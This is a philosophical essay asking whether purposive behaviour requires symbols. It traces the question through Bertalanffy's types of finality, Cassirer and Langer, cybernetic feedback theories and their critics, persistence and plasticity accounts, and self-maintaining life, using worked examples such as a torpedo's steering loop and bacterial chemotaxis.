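# Does goal-directedness require symbols? Purposive behaviour in organisms, machines and language users

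## The claim that true purposes need symbols

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. Animals, people and machines as simple as a thermostat all show it. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what must happen inside something for its behaviour to count as pursuing a purpose. Some, especially in the mid-twentieth century, gave the decisive role to symbols, meaning words, numerals and other learned signs that stand for something by convention and that people can use when that thing is absent.

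A pump with a float switch keeps a tank full. When the level drops, the float closes a circuit and the pump runs until the float rises again. If the tank leaks, the pump runs more often. A thirsty rat goes through a maze to the arm where it drank yesterday, and if someone blocks the usual corridor, it tries another. A woman has promised to water a neighbour's plant. On Thursday evening she goes to fill a can, finds the neighbour's tap shut off, and carries water over from her own kitchen.

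All three cases are goal-directed in the sense just given. But the woman is not thirsty, and she cannot see the plant when she sets out. She acts because of something that does not exist yet, a watered plant, and she could tell anyone who asked what it is. Nobody thinks the pump does anything of the kind. The rat is the hard case, and most of the argument about symbols and purpose is in effect an argument about the rat. (The promise loads the example a little, since nobody can promise without some conventional sign. Fetching water now to drink later need not involve one.)

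### Bertalanffy's types of finality

The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, put the woman in a separate class. He was a founder of general system theory, the search for principles that hold for systems whatever their parts are made of. He wanted to keep what was sound in biologists' talk of ends while rejecting vitalism, which, as he understood it, explains the directedness of living processes by an intelligence that foresees the goal. He thought there were "most definite reasons against" crediting an embryo or an insect with such an intelligence. He also thought the mistake came from confusing several things that are all called finality, so he listed them.

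Static fitness is the simplest kind. It means that an arrangement is useful for something, as fur or a layer of fat is for keeping warm and thorns are for deterring grazing cattle. Nothing in it moves towards anything, whereas the other kinds are all processes.

Some processes simply run towards a final state, and one can describe them as if the present depended on the future. Suppose a narrow pipe joins two equal tanks, and water flows through it at a rate proportional to the difference between their levels h₁ and h₂, so that dh₁/dt = −k(h₁ − h₂). The levels will end up at their average, h\*, which stays fixed because the total amount of water does. Since h₁ − h₂ equals 2(h₁ − h\*), the same law can be written as dh₁/dt = −2k(h₁ − h\*). The rate of flow then seems to depend on a level that neither tank has yet reached. Bertalanffy points out that all such formulas are another way of writing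 down ordinary causes, and that the final state does not act on the system. Physicists use them freely, he remarks, because nobody supposes that a physical system has foresight.

The next kind is directiveness based on structure, in which the arrangement of the parts leads the process to a certain result, as in a machine, or in the heart considered as a pump. This class includes the float switch, the regulation of body temperature and the other feedback mechanisms. Within it, he contrasts man-made machines, which turn out a product or a performance, with living things, in which the order of processes maintains the organism itself.

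Equifinality means that a system reaches the same final state from different starting points and by different routes. Bertalanffy connects it with open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings. A leaky bucket under a running tap is a simple example. If water enters at rate a and leaks out at b times the level h, then dh/dt = a − bh, and the level settles at a/b however full the bucket was at the start. In a closed pair of tanks, the final level does depend on how much water they began with. Vitalists were impressed that a sea-urchin germ could be divided and still yield a whole animal. It seemed to them that no machine could do this, so something must be aiming at the complete form. But the bucket has no fixed mechanism for correcting its level, and nothing in it aims at a/b. An embryo is far more complicated, and the comparison explains no embryology, but it shows that a system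 can reach the same end by different routes without anything foreseeing that end.

The remaining kind is true purposiveness, in which "the actual behavior is determined by the foresight of the goal". For this, he says, the goal must be "already present in thought" while it still lies in the future, and the thought must guide what the agent does now. He calls this kind characteristic of human behaviour. Some of the other kinds also depend on it, since he traces the fitness and working of machines to a planning intelligence. On this account, the pump keeps the tank full because an engineer foresaw a full tank.

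### The argument in three premises

Bertalanffy never lays out an argument from purpose to symbols step by step, but his remarks fit together as follows.

1. True purpose requires foresight of the goal.
2. Foresight requires the goal, which does not exist yet, to be present in thought.
3. An absent state can be present in thought only through symbols.

Therefore nothing without symbols has true purposes.

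The opening premise is his definition, so there is no point in disputing it. The step from foresight to presence in thought is nearly as safe, though his wording also requires the thought to direct the action. Someone who waters plants every Thursday out of habit would not meet this requirement just by picturing a thriving fern while doing so. Nearly all the doubt about the argument concerns the claim that only symbols can make an absent state present.

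At first, he held this claim less firmly than a simple summary suggests. In chapter 3, which condenses papers from the 1940s and 1950, he writes only that true purposiveness "is connected with the evolution of the symbolism of language and concepts". This could mean that foresight is impossible without symbols, but it could equally mean that symbols extend foresight, or that creatures who already had foresight were the ones to develop language.

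Chapter 9, which goes back to a psychiatric handbook of 1966, gives stronger evidence that he thinks true purposes need symbols. There he lists what people usually cite as distinctively human, including culture, anticipation of the future, conscious planning and true purposiveness, and says that all of these are "probably" consequences or aspects of symbolic activity. By the end of the list he drops the "probably" and says that they all "stem from the root of creative symbolic universes". Even this concerns only where human purposes come from, and a capacity could have one root in people and another in crows. But a page later, discussing mental illness, he says that animals cannot suffer from delusions of grandeur or persecution because they have no ideas "to start with". Without ideas, an animal can have no goal in thought, and so no true purpose. It is therefore fair to read him as holding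 that symbols are necessary, though this reading relies on the later chapter and on combining separate remarks.

In the same chapter, he attacks what he calls the robot model, which treats behaviour as response to stimuli and relief of tension. He thinks the model fails for much animal behaviour too. Animals explore and play, and he notes that even rats seem to "look" for problems. But he insists that rat and human behaviour differ fundamentally. His list of types has no obvious place for a rat that is active, flexible and perhaps expecting water, so it has to be classed either with pumps and hearts or with people who keep promises.

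### Cassirer, Langer and the symbol-using animal

The idea that symbols make us human was widespread by the time Bertalanffy took it up. The anthropologist Leslie White (1940) had written in *The Symbol* that "all human behavior originates in the use of symbols". Bertalanffy cites Ernst Cassirer and Susanne Langer for philosophical support, and both worked out in some detail what he mostly asserts.

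The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer argued in *An Essay on Man* (1944) that every animal has a system that receives stimuli and a system that acts on the surroundings. In humans, he wrote, a symbolic system links the two, delaying the response and putting a process of thought in its place. He therefore proposed defining man as *animal symbolicum*, the symbol-using animal, instead of the rational animal. Cassirer distinguished symbols from signals, which belong to the situation they announce. In his example, a major's dog grew excited whenever he was about to go for a walk, but was not fooled when he put on his hat and took his cane to trick it. The major always rattled a certain desk drawer before leaving, to check the lock, and had not done so that day. The dog treated the rattle as part of the walk. Symbols, by contrast, are not tied to particular situations, apply to everything, and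 can be replaced by other symbols with the same meaning.

Cassirer's best-known illustration is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. When she was nearly seven, her teacher had her hold a mug under a pump, pumped water into it, and spelled "water" into her free hand. Keller already knew some finger signs, and within a few hours she had learned thirty more. In Cassirer's reading, she had realized at the pump that everything has a name. The case is good evidence that grasping the symbolic function changes a mind quickly and thoroughly, but poor evidence that purposes begin there. In the same letter that Cassirer quotes, the teacher reports that Keller used to point at a thing and pat her teacher's hand when she wanted its name, and had done so that morning before the pump, which looks very much like pursuing something she did not yet have.

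Cassirer concludes that anticipating future events, and even planning future actions, are "not entirely beyond the reach of animal life". He bases this on experiments in which chimpanzees accepted tokens that they could later exchange for food, and on Wolfgang Köhler's observation that apes sometimes spend a long time on preparatory work that does not visibly bring them closer to the goal. He thinks symbols add a different kind of future, an ideal or a task that may lie beyond any practical need and even beyond a person's own lifetime. So Cassirer, one of the two philosophers on whom Bertalanffy relies, did not claim that purposes begin with symbols, and he would have rejected, or at least narrowed, the premise that an absent state can be present in thought only through symbols.

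One of Cassirer's observations supports the premise. Some patients who had lost part of their speech through brain damage could no longer deal with what was merely possible. A man with a paralysed right hand could not say or even repeat the sentence "I can write with my right hand", though he could easily say the same of his left. A goal is a possible state of affairs, so if losing words means losing the ability to deal with possibilities, it should also mean losing foresight. But an injury can damage two capacities at once even if neither depends on the other. Cassirer also reports that many of these patients behaved much like anyone else in practical matters, which would be odd if all practical foresight depended on the damaged capacity.

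In *The Lord of Creation* (1944), the American philosopher Susanne Langer states the disputed premise almost outright. In her vocabulary, a sign indicates that something is present or about to happen, and all intelligent animals use signs. A symbol only brings the thing to mind. Symbols let people hold on to ideas after their causes have gone and think of things that nothing around them suggests. In *Philosophy in a New Key* (1942; extracts on the Victorian Web), she calls symbols "vehicles for the conception of objects" and gives the example of someone who says "Napoleon". Listeners think of the emperor but don't bow, as they might if he walked in.

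Almost thirty years later, Langer (1971), in *The Great Shift*, drew out what this implied for animals. Among mound-building birds, the male heaps up rotting vegetation and tends it for weeks or months, opening and closing it to keep the eggs at a steady temperature. Langer denies that he does this for the chicks, although it looks that way. The animal, she writes, is "not seeking the effect of its act"; it seeks whatever conditions will let the act continue and finish. In her view, mating, building and brooding form one long act in which each impulse leads to the next, and the useful result at the end does not explain what moves the bird at any point. Her most telling example is a rat that had a strong urge to retrieve a pup when none was outside the nest, and carried its own tail instead.

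On this view, the rat in the maze is looking for conditions in which it can drink, and no thought of water leads it there. But Langer's cases are nearly all inherited routines, whereas the rat in the maze learned its route. The tail-carrying rat shows only that an animal can perform some acts without any regard for their effect. Langer covers learned behaviour by asserting that all animal reaction is instinctive and that intelligence is the skill of finding outlets for instinct, but she gives no separate argument here for this claim, which is the point at issue. She also allows that mental images, which on her account were the beginning of symbols, may occur fleetingly in animals.

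Bertalanffy, Cassirer and Langer should not be treated as three independent sources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susanne Langer* (2026), Langer worked with Cassirer from 1941 to 1945, apparently influenced *An Essay on Man*, and translated another of his books. Bertalanffy then drew on both of them.

### Aristotle and Aquinas on ends

Bertalanffy twice links true purposiveness to Aristotle, once calling it "the original Aristotelian concept". This is strange, because when Aristotle argues in the *Physics* (book II, chapter 8) that nature acts for the sake of ends, his examples are organisms that plainly do not plan. Spiders make webs and swallows make nests without inquiry or deliberation, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He adds that it is absurd to deny a purpose because one does not see the agent deliberating, since a craftsman's skill does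 not involve deliberation either. An end in this sense is what a process is for, whether or not anyone has it in mind. Most of what Aristotle counts as acting for an end would fall under Bertalanffy's other headings, especially fitness and structure.

A narrower appeal to Aristotle might be defensible. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book III) he says that children and animals share in voluntary action but not in choice, because choice involves reasoning. If true purposiveness means choice that follows deliberation, the idea has a good precedent in Aristotle. But the thirsty rat then still goes to its water voluntarily, moved by desire and by perception or imagination of what it desires, and it remains an open question whether voluntary action without choice should count as purposive.

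Thomas Aquinas defined the middle condition. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 6, article 2), he says that animals without reason do act voluntarily, but imperfectly. Perfect knowledge of an end means apprehending the thing that is the end, grasping it *as* an end, and seeing how the means relate to it. Someone with this knowledge can deliberate and choose whether to pursue the end. Imperfect knowledge means apprehending only the thing itself. An animal does this through its senses and what Aquinas calls its natural estimative power, and it moves towards the thing at once, without deliberating.

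On this division, the woman with the watering can has perfect knowledge. She knows that the plant is to be watered and that the can is for watering it, and she could decide to break her promise. The rat apprehends the water but not as its goal, though whether real rats are so limited is a matter for experiment. The division adds a distinction that Bertalanffy's scheme lacks, between having the object of one's pursuit in mind and knowing that it *is* the object of one's pursuit. It is much easier to argue that symbols are needed for the second than for the first, because to think "this is my goal, and that is a means to it" is to think about one's own aims, and it is at least plausible that words help with that.

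### What "symbol" means, and how strong the thesis is

The word "symbol" has several senses here. Bertalanffy declines to define symbolic activity in chapter 9 and refers the reader to other writings. His phrase "the symbolism of language and concepts" covers both languages, which are shared, and concepts, which may not be. Langer counts words as symbols, but also memory images, which no convention governs and nobody else can use. *Feeling the signs* (Weber, 2002) describes Langer's theory as distinguishing discursive symbols, which express ideas logically, from presentative symbols, such as works of art, which express what it is like to be alive.

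At least three senses of "symbol" need to be distinguished. A public symbol is a learned, conventional sign, such as the word "water". An internal symbol is a reusable element in a brain or program that combines with others by rules to form structured contents. For example, a program might have elements for water, a can and a plant, and combine them to form both "the water is in the can" and "the water is on the plant". A representation is any internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it, whether or not it has parts that recombine. If a rat retains some trace of where its water bottle was, and the trace leads it to the wrong place after an experimenter moves the bottle, that trace is a representation.

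The strength of the premise about absent states depends on what "symbols" means. If it means representations, the premise is close to a truism, because an absent thing can be in thought only through something that stands for it. The conclusion is then mild too, and the rat may well have true purposes. If it means public symbols, the conclusion is much stronger, since it denies true purposes to every animal without language and presumably to young infants, but the premise is then a bold claim that needs evidence. If it means internal symbols, the premise is a hypothesis about how brains and programs work, and a creature's lack of speech would not settle it either way. The argument equivocates if "symbols" means representations in the premise and public symbols in the conclusion. Langer's writing makes this mistake easy. She starts from the fact that people can think of absent things, treats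 images and words together, and arrives at a line between humans and animals that she calls "the language line".

The strongest version of the thesis is that nothing can have a goal without symbols, so the pump and the rat have none, and talk of their goals is figurative. Bertalanffy does not hold this view. He recognises several kinds of finality that involve no symbols, and he applies the word "goal" to some of them.

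Bertalanffy and Cassirer both hold a more moderate version of the claim, in which only some kinds of goal need symbols. On the stronger reading of Bertalanffy, these include every goal that an agent foresees. Cassirer limits them to ideals and tasks, which reach past practical need. Many goals fall between these two positions, including keeping the promise to the neighbour.

On the weakest version of the claim, symbols are helpful but not necessary. The woman writes "plant, Thursday" on a calendar and is less likely to forget, but she could have managed without the note. On this view, words extend the range of people's purposes or help people carry them out more reliably, and creatures without words have the same kind of purposes, only fewer or more immediate ones.

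The same evidence can count against one version of the claim and not another. A single animal that had no words but acted on foresight of an absent goal would refute Bertalanffy's position, if "symbol" means a public symbol. It would not count against the claim that promises need language, or Cassirer's claim about ideals. It also would not count against the claim that purposes need internal symbols, because the animal might have them.

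## Feedback: pursuing a target without foresight

A young fish grows fast at first, then more slowly, and levels off at about the length usual for its species. It looks as if the fish were growing towards a target. Bertalanffy had published an equation for animal growth in 1934, and he used it to show how little such an appearance need mean. In this equation, growth is the difference between building up tissue, at a constant rate E, and breaking it down, at a rate proportional to the length l:

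dl/dt = E − kl

As with the leaky bucket, the change stops when the two processes balance, which gives a final length of l\* = E/k. For an animal that starts at length l₀, the solution is

l = l\* − (l\* − l₀)e^(−kt)

The formula for the fish's present length includes its final length, although the fish has not reached that length and, strictly speaking, never will.

Suppose the fish starts at 2 centimetres, E is 10 centimetres a year and k is 0.5 per year. The final length is then 20 centimetres. The fish measures about 9.1 centimetres after one year, 13.4 after two, 17.6 after four and 19.7 after eight. When it is 12 centimetres long, it is growing at 4 centimetres a year. We can calculate this rate by subtracting breakdown from build-up (10 − 6) or by taking half of the 8 centimetres still missing. The results agree because both calculations use the same equation, as with the two connected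 tanks, but only the subtraction describes what happens in the fish. Bertalanffy admits that he himself had once defined finality as the reverse of causality.

An experimenter could distinguish this kind of growth from the pursuit of a fixed target by reducing the food supply. If E drops to 8, the fish levels off at 16 centimetres, and nothing in the equation makes up the missing 4. (Real animals may regulate their growth in other ways.) The pump does make up for a leak, because its float switch registers the level and turns the pump on when it is too low. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a target drives behaviour that shrinks the gap.

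### Torpedoes, amoebas and cats

Feedback became the basis for a theory of purpose during the Second World War. According to Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. He, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote a short paper that became one of the founding documents of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

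In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ignore what is inside a thing and consider only how its output relates to its input. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, then divide behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. A bird's soaring flight is also passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains in the air.

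Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow divide active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. By a goal they mean an end state in which the thing has come to stand in a definite "correlation", in time or space, to something else. They concede that "may be interpreted" is vague, but think the idea of purpose has a solid basis in voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose and leaves the choice of muscles to the body. They do not think that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its maker's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any particular final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, and they call it intrinsically purposeful.

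Purposeful behaviour can run with or without feedback. When a snake strikes at a frog, the movement is so fast that nothing the snake sees after starting could change it in time. The torpedo keeps receiving signals from the target and correcting its course, and they reserve the word "teleological" for this kind of behaviour. (They also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which sits badly with the snake, unless its look at the frog before striking is enough.)

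Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. This is a first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. An animal's senses and nervous system both limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail is not predicting, since it can learn only places, not times, from smell. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" considers it likely that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and suggests that this may be one of the features that set humans apart from other mammals.

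This is a rival to Bertalanffy's view because it places people further along a scale that already includes cats and some machines, and the scale does not involve symbols. But the suggestion about humans is weak. The woman who waters her neighbour's plant on Thursday is not tracking anything that moves, so her act scores zero for order of prediction, though her goal is further in the future than any archer's. A gun-control computer can solve harder trajectory problems than an archer, but this brings it no closer to making a promise. And a cat that anticipates the mouse's position foresees where its target will be, whereas Bertalanffy asked for foresight of the goal, here a caught mouse. Running to the right place does not prove that the cat has this goal in mind.

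### How a loop closes in, and how it misses

A feedback loop can steer toward a target without any foresight. Suppose a torpedo is heading 40 degrees to the right of a ship. Once a second it measures the error and turns back by g times that amount, so each turn multiplies the error by (1 − g). With g = 0.5, the error runs 40, 20, 10, 5, 2.5, and the torpedo closes in. With g = 1.5, each turn overshoots to the other side of the ship, but the error still shrinks, running 40, −20, 10, −5, 2.5. With g = 2.2, the overshoot grows, the error runs 40, −48, 58, −69, 83, and the torpedo misses. In this simple model, any g between 0 and 2 will bring the torpedo onto the target.

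Late information can do the same damage as an excessive correction. With g = 1.2 and current measurements, the error shrinks from 40 degrees to −8 and then to 1.6. But if each turn is based on the error one second earlier, a steady error of 40 is followed by errors of −8, −56, −46, 21 and 76. These calculations contain no term for hitting the ship. The torpedo needs only the present error, or a recent one, and a rule for turning.

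Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same failure in some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement. These patients may show no obvious trouble at rest, but when someone asks them to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in widening arcs as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The comparison is a good argument that human action depends on feedback, but it also shows that controlling movement by feedback is different from having a goal in mind. The patient has presumably understood the request and knows that the glass is supposed to reach the mouth, but can't steer it there. A torpedo can steer very well without having anything in mind.

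### Taylor's objection

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. Under them, a still object "exhibits behavior" if other things move around it, because it changes with respect to its surroundings. The 1943 paper does not define "correlation", and in the word's ordinary sense, any two things in some mutual relationship are correlated. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

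That last doubt is the hardest to answer. The torpedo reduces the angle between its heading and the loudest noise. Its goal could be the ship, the noise, an explosion or an angle of zero, and all of these fit the definition about equally well. People say its goal is the ship because they know what navies want. Opening the casing would help a little, since it would show which quantities the mechanism compares. But the 1943 method rules out looking inside, and an engineer who did look would find a comparison of sounds, with nothing specifically about ships.

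*Philosophy of Science* (1950) printed Taylor's criticism together with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener listed his objections and remarked that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper. They also complained that he had offered no conception of purpose of his own. Taylor accepted this rebuke and supplied one. On his account, behaviour is purposive only if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him can be said to have believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. He also pointed out that even if observers have to infer other people's purposes from behaviour, a person who is acting does not have to watch herself to learn her own.

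Taylor had the stronger argument about definitions. But we can't use his alternative to decide whether the thirsty rat acts purposively until we settle whether rats have beliefs, though his broad sense of "belief" makes it easier to say they do. His doubt about identifying goals has returned in research on artificial systems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing a system's behaviour or by searching its internal states for goals. Taylor did not go that far, since he never doubted that some agents really have purposes.

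### Missing matches and the empty mousehole

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two more serious difficulties, which concern what a goal has to be. Larry Wright quotes both at length in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*. One is that the goal-object may be missing. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the behaviour. But a man may grope in the dark for matches that are not there, or go to the refrigerator for an apple that somebody has already eaten. His behaviour clearly has a purpose, yet neither the matches nor the apple can be sending him signals. The same problem arises in cases that do not depend on conscious human decisions. A rat presses a lever to get a food pellet after the psychologist has stopped supplying them, and a baby cries for its mother when she has gone to the corner shop.

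A defender of feedback can reply that a goal need not be an external object. Wright borrows John Canfield's distinction between theories of purpose modelled on a homing torpedo and those modelled on a house with an automatic furnace. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold house compares the room's temperature with its own setting, without receiving signals from anything at 20 degrees. This partly answers Scheffler, but only by placing the goal inside the system. The position of a dial is enough to fix a furnace's goal. But the man in the dark might want the light switch as well as matches, and might reach for either with the same movements, so something in him must determine that he is looking for matches and not the switch.

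The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to explain goal-directed behaviour without appealing to signals or an inner setting. On his analysis, as Wright presents it, behaviour is directed to a goal if it is plastic, meaning that it would reach that goal from the same starting state under a variety of circumstances. The goal does not have to exist yet, since the analysis requires only that various conditions *would* lead to it. Wright points out that this has awkward results. A lump of clay dropped from a given spot would hit the same place on the floor in still air and in suitably balanced draughts, so it would count as aiming at the floor. A fish struggling in a net it cannot escape would not count as trying to get free.

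Scheffler's other difficulty, that of multiple goals, is worse for Braithwaite. A cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. In many possible circumstances, a mouse is within reach and the cat's crouching leads to a catch, so its behaviour is plastic with respect to mice. But crouching also leads to cream in just as many possible circumstances where a bowl of cream is within reach. On Braithwaite's definition, one could equally well say that the cat is waiting for cream, which it clearly is not.

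The hole is empty and there is no cream either, so nothing in front of the cat makes it true that it is waiting for a mouse. Adding more hypotheticals will not help if they all concern what the cat might come upon. The natural suggestion is that the cat expects a mouse, or at least has some internal state that stands for mice and keeps it there. This would also explain how something that does not exist can affect behaviour. Justin Garson (2008) sets out this solution for human action in *Function and Teleology*. A person's representation of their future health, together with other beliefs and desires, causes them to exercise now, so the cause still comes before its effect.

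Scheffler's cases therefore support part of Bertalanffy's argument, that at least some goals must be present in some form inside whatever pursues them. They do not support the claim that this form must be a word, since the examples include a cat, a rat and a baby. They do not quite prove that it must be a representation either. One could say that cats wait at holes because doing so has brought them or their ancestors mice, and hardly ever cream. Such a history would identify the mouse as the goal without requiring the cat to represent it. This explanation works fairly well for settled habits and instincts, but it seems strained for the man looking for matches, who may be in an unfamiliar house and searching a drawer where nobody has ever kept them.

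### Persistence and plasticity

Some theorists, chiefly Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, asked only which patterns of behaviour mark the pursuit of a goal, not what goes on inside. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, recounts Sommerhoff's example of a rat that swims to the food when its maze has been flooded. Almost all its movements differ from those it makes when running, but the goal is the same. Nagel's model was closer to the furnace, with some property of the system staying within limits as conditions vary.

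The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have revived this approach. McShea (2023) defines persistence as returning to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and plasticity as finding such a path from a wide range of starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the ship after a current pushes it off course, and plastic if it finds the ship whether the crew launch it from the south or the west. Both properties come in degrees, and researchers can measure them.

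McShea and Babcock also have a theory, called field theory, of where the guidance comes from. A small thing moves within something larger, the "field", which directs it. For the torpedo, McShea explains in *Recent Research*, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. Internal machinery is still needed. A dung beetle makes its way from the dung pile wherever it starts, but Babcock and McShea (2024) grant in *Agency as Internal Control* that it could not do so without its eyes, nerves and motor controls.

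Absent things are still a problem here, because matches that do not exist produce no field. McShea wants to extend the theory to human wants, where the things directed would be thoughts and behaviours, but he calls this extension speculative. If it succeeds, whatever directs the man groping in the dark will have to be inside him.

Definitions of this kind also cover a great deal. McShea argues that most evolutionary trends count as goal-directed to some degree, though nobody supposes that a lineage foresees anything. A ball in a bowl also fits, because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever one releases it and after every nudge. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes how Francis Heylighen deals with the ball. He treats a goal as an attractor, a state or set of states to which a system tends to return, and persistence and plasticity follow mathematically from this. He then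 excludes the ball by admitting only systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that a flow of energy keeps going. This restriction also excludes Lenia, a simulated world that has no explicit energy variable but whose patterns meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness. It would not exclude Bertalanffy's growing fish, which lives on a flow of energy and tends to 20 centimetres from any starting length.

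Others accept this breadth. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) builds directly on the 1943 view. It treats a goal as a target position in a space of possibilities, and competence as the ability to reach that position from various starting points by reducing the deviation from it. On this view, cells that build an organ are navigating a space of possible anatomies. This description is useful if it leads biologists to ask what the cells measure and how they correct deviations. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* uses such language more cautiously, as shorthand for processes that physics and chemistry could in principle explain in full.

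All of this is consistent with what Bertalanffy says about foresight. He could accept every measurement of persistence and plasticity and still deny that the torpedo or the embryo has a true purpose. McShea and Babcock (2024) do not dispute this. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, they deny that goal-directedness separates systems that can intend things from those that cannot. The rat swimming through its maze and the torpedo both score well on persistence and plasticity, and the scores do not show whether the rat has food in mind.

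### Goals that someone can state

In 1969, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished "taciturn" systems from "language oriented" ones. An observer of a taciturn system works out or simply asserts what its goal is, and from then on treats that as the system's purpose. Anyone who knows the language of a language oriented system can ask or tell it to adopt a goal, and the system can state and describe its own goals in that language.

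The torpedo is taciturn, and Taylor's complaint applies to it in full because the observer supplies its goal. The cat at the mousehole is also taciturn, even if it has a definite mouse in mind. The woman with the watering can is language oriented. Her neighbour gave her the goal in a sentence, and an observer who cannot tell whether she has come to water the plant or to look around the flat can ask her. Her answer is a kind of evidence that watching the cat cannot provide, but it does not settle the matter, because she might lie or be wrong about her own motives.

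Setting a thermostat differs from telling somebody what to do, because the user can choose only from the temperatures that the designer put on the dial. A sentence can give somebody a goal that nobody had thought of before, such as watering the fern but not the cactus until the neighbour's sister gets back from Lisbon. Pask's division is about how goals get in and out of a system. It leaves open whether a taciturn system, such as an animal that never says what it wants, can have a goal in mind.

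## Self-maintaining life: whether an organism's goals are its own

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought purpose depended less on speech than on whether a thing must keep acting to survive. A shrew will probably die if it goes a day without food, while a homing torpedo can lie in a warehouse for ten years and still be a torpedo. In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, Jonas accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing a machine that serves a purpose with a being that has one. Whether the torpedo hits the ship and blows up or misses and sinks matters to the navy, but not to the torpedo.

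An organism keeps its form while matter constantly passes through it, and it exists only as long as it keeps this exchange going. Jonas, in Weber's translation, calls this condition "dependent independence" because the organism does not depend on any particular bit of matter but must always take in more. Since it can fail to do so, Jonas concludes that its continued existence is a value for it. He also objects that cybernetics reduces an animal to perception and movement and leaves out feeling, which links the two. Hunger, for example, makes a starving dog run for a bone that a well-fed dog may see and ignore.

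It is doubtful that an organism must care about keeping going just because it has to keep going. A soap bubble may burst at any moment, and nobody thinks this matters to the bubble. Jonas could answer that the bubble does nothing to put off bursting, but he would then need to explain what kind of activity makes something care about its own survival. Langer, who also built her philosophy on living processes, rejected his belief that feeling accompanies all of them.

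Jonas also argued against views like Bertalanffy's, on the grounds that since humans evolved, it is implausible that they alone act with purpose. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) lists this among Jonas's five core ideas. It is a fair challenge to anyone who limits purpose to humans without explaining why. But Bertalanffy explains the limit by the evolution of symbols, and evolution produces new capacities as well as modifying old ones. Another of the five ideas is that people who deny that purposes exist contradict themselves, because they are pursuing a purpose in arguing. This shows at most that humans have purposes, which Bertalanffy never doubted.

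### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and has no nervous system, yet it finds its way to sugar. Several rotary motors drive its long filaments. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward fairly straight for about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles briefly, then sets off in a more or less random direction.

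The cell moves towards sugar only by delaying its tumbles while the sugar concentration is rising, since it cannot steer. An enzyme attached to receptors near the cell's surface tags a small protein with phosphate, and the tagged protein makes the motors reverse, which causes a tumble. When sugar occupies more of the receptors, the tagging slows and the run lasts longer. Other enzymes then slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which brings the tagging back to its usual rate. The methyl groups therefore serve as a record of how much sugar there was a few seconds earlier, and the cell's behaviour depends on how the current concentration compares with that record.

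Suppose, to simplify, that the cell can move only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second. Runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average, and runs down it last 1 second. Each tumble is equally likely to leave the cell facing either way, so half of its runs go the wrong way. On average, one run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. The cell therefore climbs the gradient at 4 micrometres a second, or about 120 body lengths a minute.

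This behaviour involves no foresight, since the bacterium's only record is of the recent past. It is purposeful under the 1943 definition, but, as in other cases, the goal is hard to identify. It could be the sugar, a higher concentration, or a steady rate of tagging. Jonas would say that the bacterium's goal is its own survival. His successors tried to make the same claim without relying on feeling.

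### Autopoiesis, adaptivity and closure

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined living things by autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and set it off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. In a cell, metabolism makes the enzymes and membrane that keep metabolism going. Maturana and Varela at first denied that such systems have goals, but Varela later changed his mind. In a passage that Weber quotes, he wrote that there is "no food significance in sucrose" until a bacterium swims towards it and metabolises it. On this view, the sugar is food only because an organism lives on it.

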